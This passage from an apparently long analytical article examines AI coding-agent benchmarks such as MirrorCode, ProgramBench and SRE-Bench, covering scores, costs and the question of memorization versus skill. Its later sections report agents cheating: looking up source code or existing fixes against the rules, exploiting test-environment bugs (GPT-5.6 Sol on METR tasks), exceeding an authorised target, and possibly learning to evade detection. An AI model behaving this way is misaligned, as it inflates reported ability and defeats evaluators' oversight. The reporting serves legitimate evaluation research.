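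The Decoder reports that failed attempts usually passed at least 90% of the tests. A version of gotree that passed 90% would still fail about 200 tests, and nobody could swap it for the original without first finding out which functions were wrong. It could still be a useful start for a programmer, or for another agent with a larger budget.

Epoch AI sorts the programs into small, medium and large. All the models The Decoder covers reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identifiers, and parseqsv. Ten of the 25 programs are small, so at least seven of the 17 with a perfect run are medium or large.

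The sources disagree about the large programs. According to The Decoder, no model solved any of them. But the paper, as quoted by Clark, reports that agents rebuilt "even larger programs than gotree", such as pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has about 61,000 lines of code. Both accounts could be right, because the paper also describes gotree as successfully rebuilt even though no version passed every test. If pkl came similarly close, the paper could call it rebuilt while The Decoder counted it as unsolved.

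Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty. Clark lists qsv_select at 87,000 lines, more than pkl, but the command only selects and reorders the columns of a data file. The count probably covers the larger toolkit that qsv_select belongs to.

Agents struggled most with ruff, which checks Python code for errors and poor style and can reformat it. A formatter has to decide where to break long lines, and each break can affect how much room is left for the next. Agents also had particular trouble with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library that checks whether an email really comes from its stated sender. Greenblatt expected software with elaborate algorithms to be harder, and a mathematics package is a good example. When such a program gives an unexpected answer, the agent can see that its method is wrong, but the answer may contain few clues about the right one. In the `tally`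 example, by contrast, almost every output gave a clue to the rule behind it.

Size alone would also lower the number of perfect scores, even if every part of a large program were easy. If an agent got each separate behaviour right 99.9% of the time, it would reproduce a program with 100 behaviours perfectly in about 90% of attempts, one with 1,000 in about 37%, and one with 5,000 in less than 1%. An agent can therefore miss a perfect score on a large program without having met anything it couldn't understand. The share of tests passed helps to distinguish occasional slips from real gaps in ability, which are more likely in the four programs that never reached 99%.

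### What a larger budget buys

One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days, over 30 times as long as the gotree run, and cost $2,600, with no human involvement. If The Decoder is right about the large programs, the agent's program still failed at least one test. The run shows that an agent with compaction can work for weeks without a person restarting it, though the run's length doesn't show how much progress the agent made in the final week.

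The 19-day run cost about $6 an hour, compared with about $18 for gotree. An agent can spend a lot of a long run waiting for programs and tests to finish, and models differ in price and speed, so days of running time are a bad measure of how much work an agent has done.

Many software benchmarks cap spending at $10 or less. If the gotree run spent money at a steady rate, a $10 cap would have ended it after about 34 minutes, and Opus 4.7 would have looked unable to do a task it could nearly complete.

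The results for pkl come closest to testing the budget's effect. In the April results, which covered four programs, attempts at pkl stopped at a billion tokens, about $550, without a complete rebuild. By June, Opus 4.7 had rebuilt it. The full benchmark gave large programs a bigger budget, so the extra tokens may have made the difference. But the model had changed too, since the strongest in April was Opus 4.6. Separating the two effects would require running the same model on the same program with several budgets.

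Most of the tokens in a billion-token run are text that the model has already processed, so the total overstates the work done. The scaffold resends the whole prompt with every tool call, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens adds up to a billion over 10,000 calls. Providers usually charge much less for the repeated text.

Newer models aren't consistently cheaper. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5's higher price can still be worth paying if it finishes programs that GPT-5 couldn't, but it is harder to justify for programs that both can rebuild.

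### Change since 2025, and the later leaderboard

According to Epoch AI, the leading models of mid-2025 would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The best score therefore almost doubled in a year. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 32%, close to the older figure, so the gap between companies in June 2026 was about as large as the best score's gain over the previous year.

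The percentages understate the change because they count a calendar utility and pkl equally, although pkl is far more work to rebuild. They also can't rise much further before the benchmark stops distinguishing between models, since the best runs on 21 of the 25 programs already score 99% or higher. Clark thinks MirrorCode is "perhaps a little too easy".

Epoch AI's public leaderboard uses a harder selection and different rules, so nobody should place its scores next to the paper's.

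| | June 2026 paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | 15 medium and large |
| Languages | Six for small and medium programs | Two, generally Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

The leaderboard reports the average rate of perfect rebuilds over three attempts at each of 30 tasks. Leaving out the small programs can lower a model's score a lot with no change in ability. If Opus 4.7 rebuilt all ten small programs every time, its 56% across 25 programs would mean it rebuilt only four of the other 15, or about 27%. The leaderboard's token budget for medium programs is ten times what the paper allowed, which should raise scores on them. Its time limit would have stopped the 19-day run after little more than a third of its length.

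Such testing is expensive. At the price of the April attempts at pkl, an attempt that used its full budget of 10 billion tokens would cost $5,500, and 90 such attempts with one model would cost about half a million dollars. Most attempts should use far less, but the possible cost limits how many models anyone can test and how often they can repeat a run.

New models have also come out since June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, apparently entered the leaderboard below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This fits a wider pattern that Lee describes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Lee's combined score for it on software engineering benchmarks was 164, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. By November both companies had newer models at the top of Epoch AI's general index, so the 56% reflects what agents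 could do in mid-2026.

Those newer models rank high, but a high ranking may mean little for less precisely defined work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

### One large task or many small ones

A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) thinks the benchmark overstates the agents' abilities. The reader argues that the target programs are mostly collections of standard functions, and that the training data contains plenty of examples of each. With a reference program, documentation and tests, an agent can rebuild them one familiar function at a time and needs little skill in designing a large system. The reader finds 56% disappointing for nearly ideal conditions and attributes much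 of it to the easiest programs.

The objection is a sharper version of the relay-of-strangers argument, and it is partly persuasive. A toolkit with 40 commands does break into pieces more easily than an operating system. But gotree's commands all have to read, store and print the same trees, so the agent must choose a way to represent a tree that suits every command, including those it hasn't examined yet. A bad choice would cause problems across the program, though the agent can recover by rewriting the shared code and rerunning the tests, which is the advantage Greenblatt describes. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require comparing MirrorCode's results with those of a timed relay of people.

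Clark thinks agents' improvement at coding matters less than their ability to "self-orient", that is, to find their way around an unfamiliar system by trying things and watching what happens. He suggests that very capable agents might learn to reproduce many kinds of things they interact with, and eventually build their own industrial civilisation from black-box access to ours.

The first half of this has some support, since the agents did find the rules of an unfamiliar program, but the second half goes far beyond the evidence. Most of what made `tally` easy to investigate would be missing in a factory or a chemical process. A command-line program usually responds in a fraction of a second, gives the same output for the same input, and isn't damaged by a million bad inputs. A factory or a chemical process responds slowly and gives noisy results, and some experiments on it can't be repeated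 because they break it.

An agent can use the visible tests to see which features matter, to get realistic inputs it might never think of, and to notice when a change has broken something that used to work. Every MirrorCode agent had these tests, so the scores don't show how much they contributed and how much the reference program did. *ProgramBench* (2026) allows agents to rely only on the executable and its documentation to learn how the program should behave.

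## Rebuilding a program with no tests to check against

MirrorCode's agents could run about two-thirds of the tests for each program, so they knew what somebody had thought worth checking. Most real projects don't come with such a list. Greenblatt expects agents to manage by writing their own tests, but the relay-of-strangers argument assumed that tests already existed. ProgramBench bears on this disagreement because its agents never see a test. John Yang, a doctoral student at Stanford, released it in May 2026 with colleagues at Meta, Stanford and Harvard. Agents did very badly on it at first. By October they apparently got most of the programs nearly right, though seldom completely right. A lack of tests seems to be a serious handicap that agents can largely overcome.

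### What the agent has to find out

The benchmark contains 200 open-source programs. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the median 8,635 and the largest 2.7 million. Many are small terminal utilities such as jq, which extracts data from JSON files, but the list also includes the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video between formats. The agent gets the executable and its user documentation, plus any files it couldn't reasonably make itself, such as images. As on MirrorCode, it can run the executable but can't read it, and it has no internet access. It may write its copy in any language and organise the code in any way, because the hidden tests check only what the copy does.

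In the `tally` example, a sample test raised the question of how the program orders ties. A ProgramBench agent has no sample test, so it has to think of that question itself. Yang's team compares this to a developer asking a product manager what a command should print. The manager always answers correctly but never volunteers anything.

In a 2026 interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2*, Yang calls ProgramBench a test of curiosity. He says FFmpeg handles so many formats and encodings that an agent will fail if it hasn't tried enough of them, no matter how good it is at engineering.

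### How an agent wrote the tests

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests. Unlike the agents that would later face these tests, it could read each program's source code. According to *ProgramBench*, it studied the code, the documentation and any existing tests, ran the program on various inputs, and recorded the results as conditions that a copy must meet. For example, a copy might have to print certain text, create a certain file or return a certain exit code, a number that signals success or a type of failure. The agent kept measuring line coverage, the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs, and wrote more tests for lines not yet covered.

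Some tests written this way check almost nothing, such as only that the program exits normally. An automatic filter flagged these, and the agent had to revise them. Yang's team measured the filter's effect with a dummy program that does nothing useful. The dummy passed 18.5% of the tests written without the filter and 3.7% of those written with it. The team then removed the tests that the dummy still passed, along with any that the original program didn't pass every time. That left 248,853 tests, with between 224 and 14,645 per program and a median of 770.

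On a sample of 100 programs, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. This comparison overstates the generated tests' advantage, because many projects only have tests for individual functions. On the twelve projects whose own tests run the whole program, as ProgramBench's do, the generated tests covered 62% of the lines, compared with 66% for the projects' own. They fell more than ten points short on four of the twelve, including FFmpeg, where they covered 47% against 59%. More than half of FFmpeg's lines never run during the generated tests, so a copy could pass every test and still lack many features. Running a line once is also a weak check on it. For example, testing a calendar function with one ordinary date will run most of its code without showing how it handles leap years.

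A test writer that can read the code may also test things that an outsider would never try. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an essay critical of the benchmark, gives the extreme example of a program with a back door that behaves normally until it receives one particular string. It also gives a real example, saying that the hidden tests for seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, use two subcommands, including `kfreq`, that don't appear in the documentation the agent receives. Yang's team had audited all 200 programs and found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand. If the essay is right, the audit missed at least one program.

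The team argues that every task is solvable because the agent can run any command and the original programs pass all their tests. A perfect copy would therefore pass, but an agent might not be able to discover everything the copy has to do, since nothing would prompt it to type `kfreq`. The highest achievable score is probably a little below 100%, though the exact figure is unknown.

Another complaint came from a reader of the essay, who found that one of the original programs had failed 79 of its tests, about a tenth of the total. The benchmark excludes those tests from scoring, so they can't count against an agent.

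### The launch results and the first complete rebuild

At launch, none of the nine models Yang's team tried fully resolved any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%). On average, it made 93 model calls and cost $3.81 per program. Six of the nine models didn't reach 95% on any program. Models did better on simple tools, such as the file manager nnn, and worse on FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

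The count of solved tasks stayed at zero for about a week. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, then announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved cmatrix at two different settings, using C at one and Python at the other. The program fills the terminal with falling characters like the screens in the film *The Matrix*. Yang considers it one of the easiest of the 200 programs.

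*GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, by SuanNi, gives a second-hand account of the runs. At the "high" setting, which makes the model reason for longer, GPT-5.5 spent ten rounds trying more than 40 combinations of options. It then wrote the whole program in C and corrected it in five places. At the highest setting, it worked through 27 checks before writing a Python version. At the default setting, it failed, partly because its program didn't handle a double dash, which conventionally marks the end of a command's options. A user might never type one, but an experienced tester would normally try it.

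These settings made a large difference across the benchmark. On the leaderboard that *ProgramBench* published on 11 May, GPT-5.5 almost resolved 1.5% of the programs at its default setting, 5% at "high" and 13.5% at the highest. It fully resolved one of the 200 programs at each of the two higher settings and none at the default.

### Later scores, and what they measure

An aggregator's copy of the leaderboard from October 2026 lists Claude Opus 5.5 as almost resolving 141 of the programs (70.5%). A copied table is a weak source for an exact figure, but even half that score would be more than ten times the best result at launch, five months earlier.

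Full resolution remained much rarer. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a score of 7.00%, third among 66 models. This score is most likely the model's full-resolution rate on ProgramBench, since the reported margin of error, 1.81 percentage points, is what 14 successes in 200 tasks would produce.

Vals AI runs its own tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. It set Fable 5.1 to maximum effort. Because the model often refused tasks that touched on biology or cybersecurity, Vals AI let Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answer in its place. On a different benchmark, these substitutes helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and Fable 5.1's score fell from 22.9% to 10.7% when Vals AI counted those tasks as failures. Some of the 14 programs may therefore be partly the work of an older model.

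The problem was worse with the previous version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic screened every prompt for risky subjects, including cybersecurity, and evaluators could have Opus 4.8 answer any prompt that the filter caught. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% substitution rate on ProgramBench, so the results attributed to Fable 5 measured Opus 4.8. Probing an unfamiliar executable presumably looks too much like reverse engineering to pass the filter.

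On 1 September, AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that ranks models, put Fable 5.1 first on ProgramBench with 87.6% but didn't name the measure, so readers could easily mistake the figure for the full-resolution rate. It can't be that rate if Vals AI's figure is even roughly right. It could be an average share of tests passed, or it could come from Anthropic's multi-episode version of the benchmark, which isn't comparable with the standard single run. Yang's team advises against averages because every program has very easy tests, such as whether it prints its help text.

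In the interview, published in June, Yang guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year or a year and a half, calling one year optimistic. Opus 5.5 was already close to that in October by the looser measure, but on the strict measure, which is the benchmark's official one, 7% is still far from the 80%, or 160 programs, he had in mind.

### The arithmetic of full resolution

Strict scoring over hundreds of tests produces large gaps of this kind. If an agent failed each test independently at the one-in-a-thousand rate assumed for gotree, it would pass all 770 tests of a median program about 46% of the time. The chance would be 80% with the smallest set of 224 tests and less than one in two million with the largest set of 14,645. Agents with the same skill can therefore get very different results depending on how many tests were written.

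A program with 770 tests can fail 38 of them and still count as almost resolved. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each test would fail about 23 on average, so it would meet that standard nearly every time, but its chance of passing all 770 would be less than one in ten billion. Moving from almost resolved to fully resolved requires removing nearly all the remaining errors, and a few more hours of the same work may not be enough.

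Real failures come in clusters, however. Opus 4.7's attempt at cmatrix at a high-effort setting failed 19 tests, and SuanNi traces all of them to two bugs. The copy rejected colour names containing capital letters, which the original accepted. It also returned the wrong exit code after an invalid colour, which accounted for eight of the failures. A programmer could probably have fixed both bugs in a few minutes.

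Perfect scores are more common when errors cluster. An agent that passes an average of 99.9% of 770 tests fails 0.77 tests per attempt. If every bug breaks ten tests, that means one bug in every 13 attempts. The other 12 attempts are perfect, so the success rate is about 92%, compared with 46% if errors were independent.

It also makes single results erratic. A commenter on the essay about seqtk was surprised that Opus 4.7 scored 2.9% while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.5%, and suspected a fault in the benchmark. That may be the cause, but a copy that fails to build or crashes at the start would also fail almost every test, however good the rest of its code was.

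### Why agents did so much better on MirrorCode

As of mid-2026, Opus 4.7 had solved 56% of MirrorCode's programs but none of ProgramBench's, although both benchmarks require a perfect score on tests that the agent can't see in full. Program size can't explain the difference. Gotree, which Opus 4.7 rebuilt except for one failed test, has nearly twice as many lines as the median ProgramBench program. When ProgramBench launched, no model could fully rebuild even its smallest programs.

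| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can run | About two-thirds | None |
| Programming language | Set by the evaluators | Chosen by the agent |
| Time limit | None | 6 hours |
| Other limits | 1 billion tokens, more for large programs | 1,000 steps, no cap on cost |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |

The missing tests probably matter most. If Opus 4.7 had been able to run a random two-thirds of the cmatrix tests, as on MirrorCode, it would almost certainly have seen both of its bugs while it could still fix them. The exit-code bug broke eight tests, and the chance that all eight would be in the hidden third is about one in 6,600. The chance of missing the bug with the colour names is even smaller. On ProgramBench, the agent could have found the bugs by typing a colour in capitals and checking the exit code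 after a mistake, but it had to think of doing so.

The limits on time and steps explain less. In the 1,800 runs at launch, agents submitted their programs voluntarily 98.1% of the time, and only one run reached 1,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception, running out of time on 29 of its 200 programs. Yang's team concludes that the limits weren't holding the models back. That is fair for those runs, but the 14-hour gotree run would have exceeded the six-hour limit, so the limit would matter more if agents chose to work longer.

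Agents on ProgramBench mostly chose to stop early. Gotree cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench attempt, and no rule prevented the agent from spending more on ProgramBench. GPT-5.4 was the most extreme case, averaging 16 calls per program and, in 39.5% of its runs, never changing a file after creating it. A MirrorCode agent that did the same would see a list of failed tests and have an obvious reason to continue. Without tests, an agent can't easily distinguish a finished program from one whose faults it hasn't found. Early stopping is therefore partly a result of the missing tests, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate causes.

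GPT-5.5's results at three effort settings give the best indication of how much extra effort can achieve without tests. The share of programs it almost resolved rose ninefold from the default to the highest setting, with the same model, scaffold and rules. Extra effort doesn't always help so much. Opus 4.7 rose only from 3% to 4.5% at its higher setting, and Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.7 at launch despite spending $27 per program. How the agent uses the effort seems to matter, and the winning runs on cmatrix used much of it to probe how the original program behaved.

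The scaffold did little to encourage this. Yang's team used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, so that differences in score would reflect the models. The team also points out that a scaffold tuned to a handful of tasks can make agents look better than they are. But a company that wanted a working copy would tune its scaffold, perhaps by telling the agent to keep comparing the two programs on random inputs until their outputs matched. Greenblatt's scaffold relied on similar instructions, so ProgramBench's launch scores are a poor guide to what agents could have done with such help.

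Many ProgramBench programs are also awkward to probe with a script because they respond to keys and redraw the screen, instead of taking a command and printing a result as MirrorCode's programs do. Examples include file managers, typing games and htop, which shows a constantly changing list of running processes. This fits Greenblatt's expectation that agents do worse on software that is hard to test automatically.

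Yang's team tried changing the programming language and allowing internet access, but didn't try giving agents some of the tests or a more demanding scaffold, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgement. The October score supports Greenblatt's view over the idea that agents depend on ready-made tests, because Opus 5.5 apparently reproduced at least 95% of the tested behaviour on most of the programs without seeing any of the tests.

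It is less clear how much of that behaviour the agent discovered. All 200 programs are public, and Yang's team says the models certainly saw them in training. An agent that remembered seqtk's source code could include `kfreq` without finding it by experiment.

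## Whether the scores reflect skill, memory or shortcuts

An agent that rebuilds a program correctly may have worked out how the program behaves, remembered its public source code, or found the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look. Sceptics suspect that memory and shortcuts account for much of the recent progress. Which one it was matters to a company that wants to replace a private tool, because no model has trained on that tool's code and the answer isn't online. Nobody can fully rule out memory for public programs, but the best agents also do well on large programs written in secret to test this. Shortcuts have raised some scores on bug-fixing benchmarks by 14 to 21 points and left one model without a usable time-horizon estimate.

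### What a model can remember

The rebuilt programs don't look like near-verbatim copies of source code from the model's training data, which would be the crudest use of memory. In *ProgramBench*, the rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals.

A model can also memorize what a program does and reproduce that behavior with different code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) calls this functional memorization. A check for matching text will miss it, because two pieces of code can behave identically and share almost no lines. If the invented `tally` utility were a real public program, a model might have memorized that it lists ties in order of first appearance, and then write its own code to do that without testing how `tally` orders ties.

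A model trained on hundreds of command-line tools will know general conventions such as the double dash, as an experienced programmer would. That knowledge works just as well on a private program, so it counts as skill for most purposes. The objection that scores reflect memory is about knowledge of the particular program, which an agent would not have for private software.

### Memory on public programs

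Epoch AI concluded that memory didn't dominate MirrorCode's results, based on a screen for signs that agents had memorised the programs. Agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed on some that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI accepts that memory may still have contributed.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much memory helps. The successes suggest that an agent can succeed without the kind of memory the screen detects, and the failures show that having such memory doesn't guarantee success. Famous programs are more likely to be memorised, but they may also be larger and harder, which would hide any benefit from memory. A better test would compare remembered and unfamiliar programs of the same difficulty, though a set of only 25 programs would contain few such pairs.

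Epoch AI expects the abilities that MirrorCode measures to carry over to unseen code. It keeps three of the 25 programs private, which makes it harder for companies to train on those tasks. But a model could still remember the original code if that code is public.

A METR staff member found MirrorCode's tasks too unlike the rest of METR's suite, but didn't mention memorisation. The comment is a reason not to read a MirrorCode result as a general time horizon, but it isn't evidence that agents remembered the answers.

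Yang's team tried to make memory less useful by forcing agents to write in a different language from the original program's. If agents had been reproducing source code from memory, their scores should have fallen. *ProgramBench* reports that scores dropped noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, but rose by 4.2 points for all three GPT models and hardly changed for the other models.

The GPT models' improvement can't have come from better recall. The team suggests that the rule pushed models into languages that suited them better, and the share of runs in Python did rise from 36% to 51%. But a change of language could also lower a score for reasons unrelated to memory. The Claude models' scores may have fallen because they could no longer use remembered code, or just because they had to use a language they were worse at.

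The rule also made less difference than it might seem, because agents in the main experiment could choose any language and had already picked a different one from the original's in half of all runs. A model that remembers how a program behaves can also reproduce that behaviour in any language. The experiment makes word-for-word copying an unlikely explanation for the GPT models' scores, but it provides little evidence for or against functional memorization in any of the models.

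### Software written in secret

The surest way to make sure an agent doesn't remember a program is to test it on one that has never been public. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes SRE-Bench, a benchmark for which specialists wrote 19 programs from scratch. The programs average about 16,900 lines, slightly more than gotree, and include games, file compressors, network software, firmware for an imaginary chip and harmless imitations of malware. The work took more than 5,000 hours, which helps explain why most benchmarks use public code.

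The agent gets a compiled program and has to find out how it works, which is called reverse engineering. It is allowed to take the file apart with professional tools, which MirrorCode and ProgramBench forbid. The team produced 262 versions of the 19 programs by compiling them in different ways, often with added protection against analysis. Each version has six tasks, and an agent must complete all six to solve it.

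In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra solved 88.0% of these versions in one attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Spence and colleagues reported almost identical figures for both models, and 82.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those runs took place inside the companies, with no cap on spending and without the safeguards that make public models refuse risky requests. Spence's group includes OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and the programs are secret, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

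Under public conditions, with a simpler scaffold and limits of 500 steps and six hours, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 31.5% of the versions that produced a gradable result. Astra solved 82.3%, but only 181 of its 262 runs counted because it often refused to do the work. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) scores missing results as zero, and by that rule Astra's score would be 57% (149 of 262). None of Astra's runs on the games counted, and the games were its weakest area in OpenAI's own tests.

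The games measure how well an agent understands a program, which is a different skill from rebuilding one. The agent has to find six hidden behaviours that the manual doesn't mention and submit a series of moves that triggers each one, but it doesn't have to write any part of the game. An agent that did this perfectly might still be unable to organise 20,000 lines of new code, and one that rebuilds programs well might be poor at reading machine code.

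The file compressors come closest to a rebuilding task. The agent gets a program that compresses files into an unknown format and must write the missing program that restores them byte for byte. The results for these two groups differ greatly. The table shows how often each model solved a version in one attempt, averaged over the four programming languages in the figures from Spence and colleagues.

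| Model, without safeguards or spending cap | File compressors | Games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8% | 12.5% |

The compressor results are good evidence that agents can work out complicated behaviour they have never seen and write working software from it. The restoring program is only part of what a full rebuild would need, but the agent can't write it from memory of the original.

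The gap between the columns also fits Greenblatt's argument about checking. An agent can compress a file of its own and see whether its new program restores it. The games' hidden behaviours produce no message or visible change, so the agent can't tell when it has found one. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the argument.

Astra solved 99.2% of the versions at least once in four attempts, but identifying the successful attempts requires a grader that knows the answers. On 69 of the 262 versions, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so a user without the answers would have to work out which attempts to trust.

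#### How much public code helps

Spence and colleagues also tried to measure the benefit of public code. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 the same kind of compression task with three programs, each compiled in eight ways without added protection.

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | Average cost | GPT-5.5 solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 |
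| Public gzip code with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 |
| New, full-sized SRE-Bench program | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 |

The team concludes that a large program built mostly from public code can be as easy as a small private one, because the model recognises it. Recognition is probably part of the explanation, but the full-sized program combines six modified compression methods with its own error correction, so it might be harder than gzip even for a model unfamiliar with both. A fairer comparison would use public and private programs of equal complexity.

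Recognising a program may also matter more in reverse engineering than in MirrorCode or ProgramBench. An agent that recognises gzip learns at once what the file is for. On the two rebuilding benchmarks, the agent can already get this from the documentation, so memory helps less.

GPT-5.5 rebuilt 44% of MirrorCode's programs but solved only 3.8% of the SRE-Bench versions under public conditions. This difference should not be taken as a measure of memory, because on SRE-Bench the model had no tests to run and much tighter limits, and about half the versions had protection designed to stop it.

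Smaller studies can't settle the question either. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents with people on two short reverse-engineering challenges, and acknowledges that the experiment can't rule out earlier exposure to the source code.

Security tests give another reason to be cautious about scores on old material. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but 39.0% on a new version made from flaws found between June and August 2026. OpenAI made the new version because it was concerned that models might have been exposed to the older flaws. Some of the drop may be due to harder tasks, since OpenAI says a perfect score on the new version may be impossible.

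### When agents look up the answer

An agent may remember an answer from training, but it can also find one during the test. To measure this, Yang's team repeated ProgramBench with internet access for four models. The instructions still forbade cheating. Nine AI judges reviewed each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had broken the rules. Most violations involved looking up the source code.

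*ProgramBench* reports that the judges flagged 36% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Claude Opus 4.6, 20% by Gemini 3 Flash and 1% by GPT 5 mini. GPT 5 mini's low rate may be due more to short runs than to honesty. In the main experiment it averaged only 15 model calls per program, which left little opportunity to look anything up.

These rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three models with high rates. Yang's team decided it couldn't rely on detection and had to block the internet. The main ProgramBench scores come from runs without internet access, so this kind of cheating doesn't explain them.

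Many other benchmarks allow internet access. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench, for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort and judged that the model had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of the successful ones. Jain then restricted internet access, removed the projects' later history and ran the benchmark again.

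| SWE-bench Pro | Usual conditions | Leaks closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The fall in scores is stronger evidence than the 63%, because it doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement. If the auditor was right, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but closing the leaks lowered its score by only 14. So the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. It may have solved some of them from memory, which closing the leaks doesn't affect.

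Leaks distort comparisons between models more than estimates of their general level of ability. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under the usual conditions but by only 6.0 with the leaks closed, with both models at maximum effort, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark, and the GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

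Cursor sells its own model and promotes a benchmark built from private code, so it benefits from doubts about public benchmarks. But its model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so Jain is less likely to have chosen the results to flatter the company. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed one of the leaks.

Jain observed that agents tried more shortcuts when they were instructed to keep working without stopping, and Greenblatt gave his agents such instructions. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across an answer.

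MirrorCode blocks internet access and is better protected against cheating than most benchmarks. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current scaffold. Lookups are therefore an unlikely explanation for the gotree result, though newer agents may be more resourceful than the ones Epoch AI tested.

An agent can also take a shortcut without finding an existing answer, by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails in normal use. *SpecBench* (2026), from the company Weco AI, measures this by comparing scores on visible and hidden tests. For a database, the visible tests check each type of command separately, and the hidden tests combine several commands in one query. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the agent wrote its code for the visible tests, but it could also mean that the agent made an honest attempt and found the combinations difficult.

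### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating affected METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol the most. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. By that definition, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold.

METR then had to decide how to score those attempts. Suppose an agent tries ten tasks of about the same length, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats successfully on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is two out of five, or 40%. METR calculates the time horizon from these success rates, so the scoring rule can change it substantially.

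| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than the factor of 20 that Greenblatt estimated between easy-to-verify tasks and METR's suite. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that, by the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The same rule puts it behind Claude Mythos Preview.

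Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure treats the model as unable to do any of the tasks on which it cheated, although Jain's results suggest that models can often solve such tasks honestly. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and would bias the result if the model cheated mainly on tasks it found hard.

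The usual rule is the most useful one for someone delegating work who needs the agent to follow instructions. As an estimate of ability, 11.3 hours is more likely to be too low than too high. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

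Newer models may cheat less. In a security test based on difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of rule-breaking. METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. In that case, METR would calculate a single time horizon, but it would count undetected cheating as success.

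## Building software from incomplete requirements

An agent that rebuilds an existing program can answer most questions about how it should behave by running the original. This was true even on ProgramBench, where agents never saw a test. Most new software has no original to run, only a written description that leaves things out. Sceptics say the rebuilding benchmarks therefore left out much of the real work.

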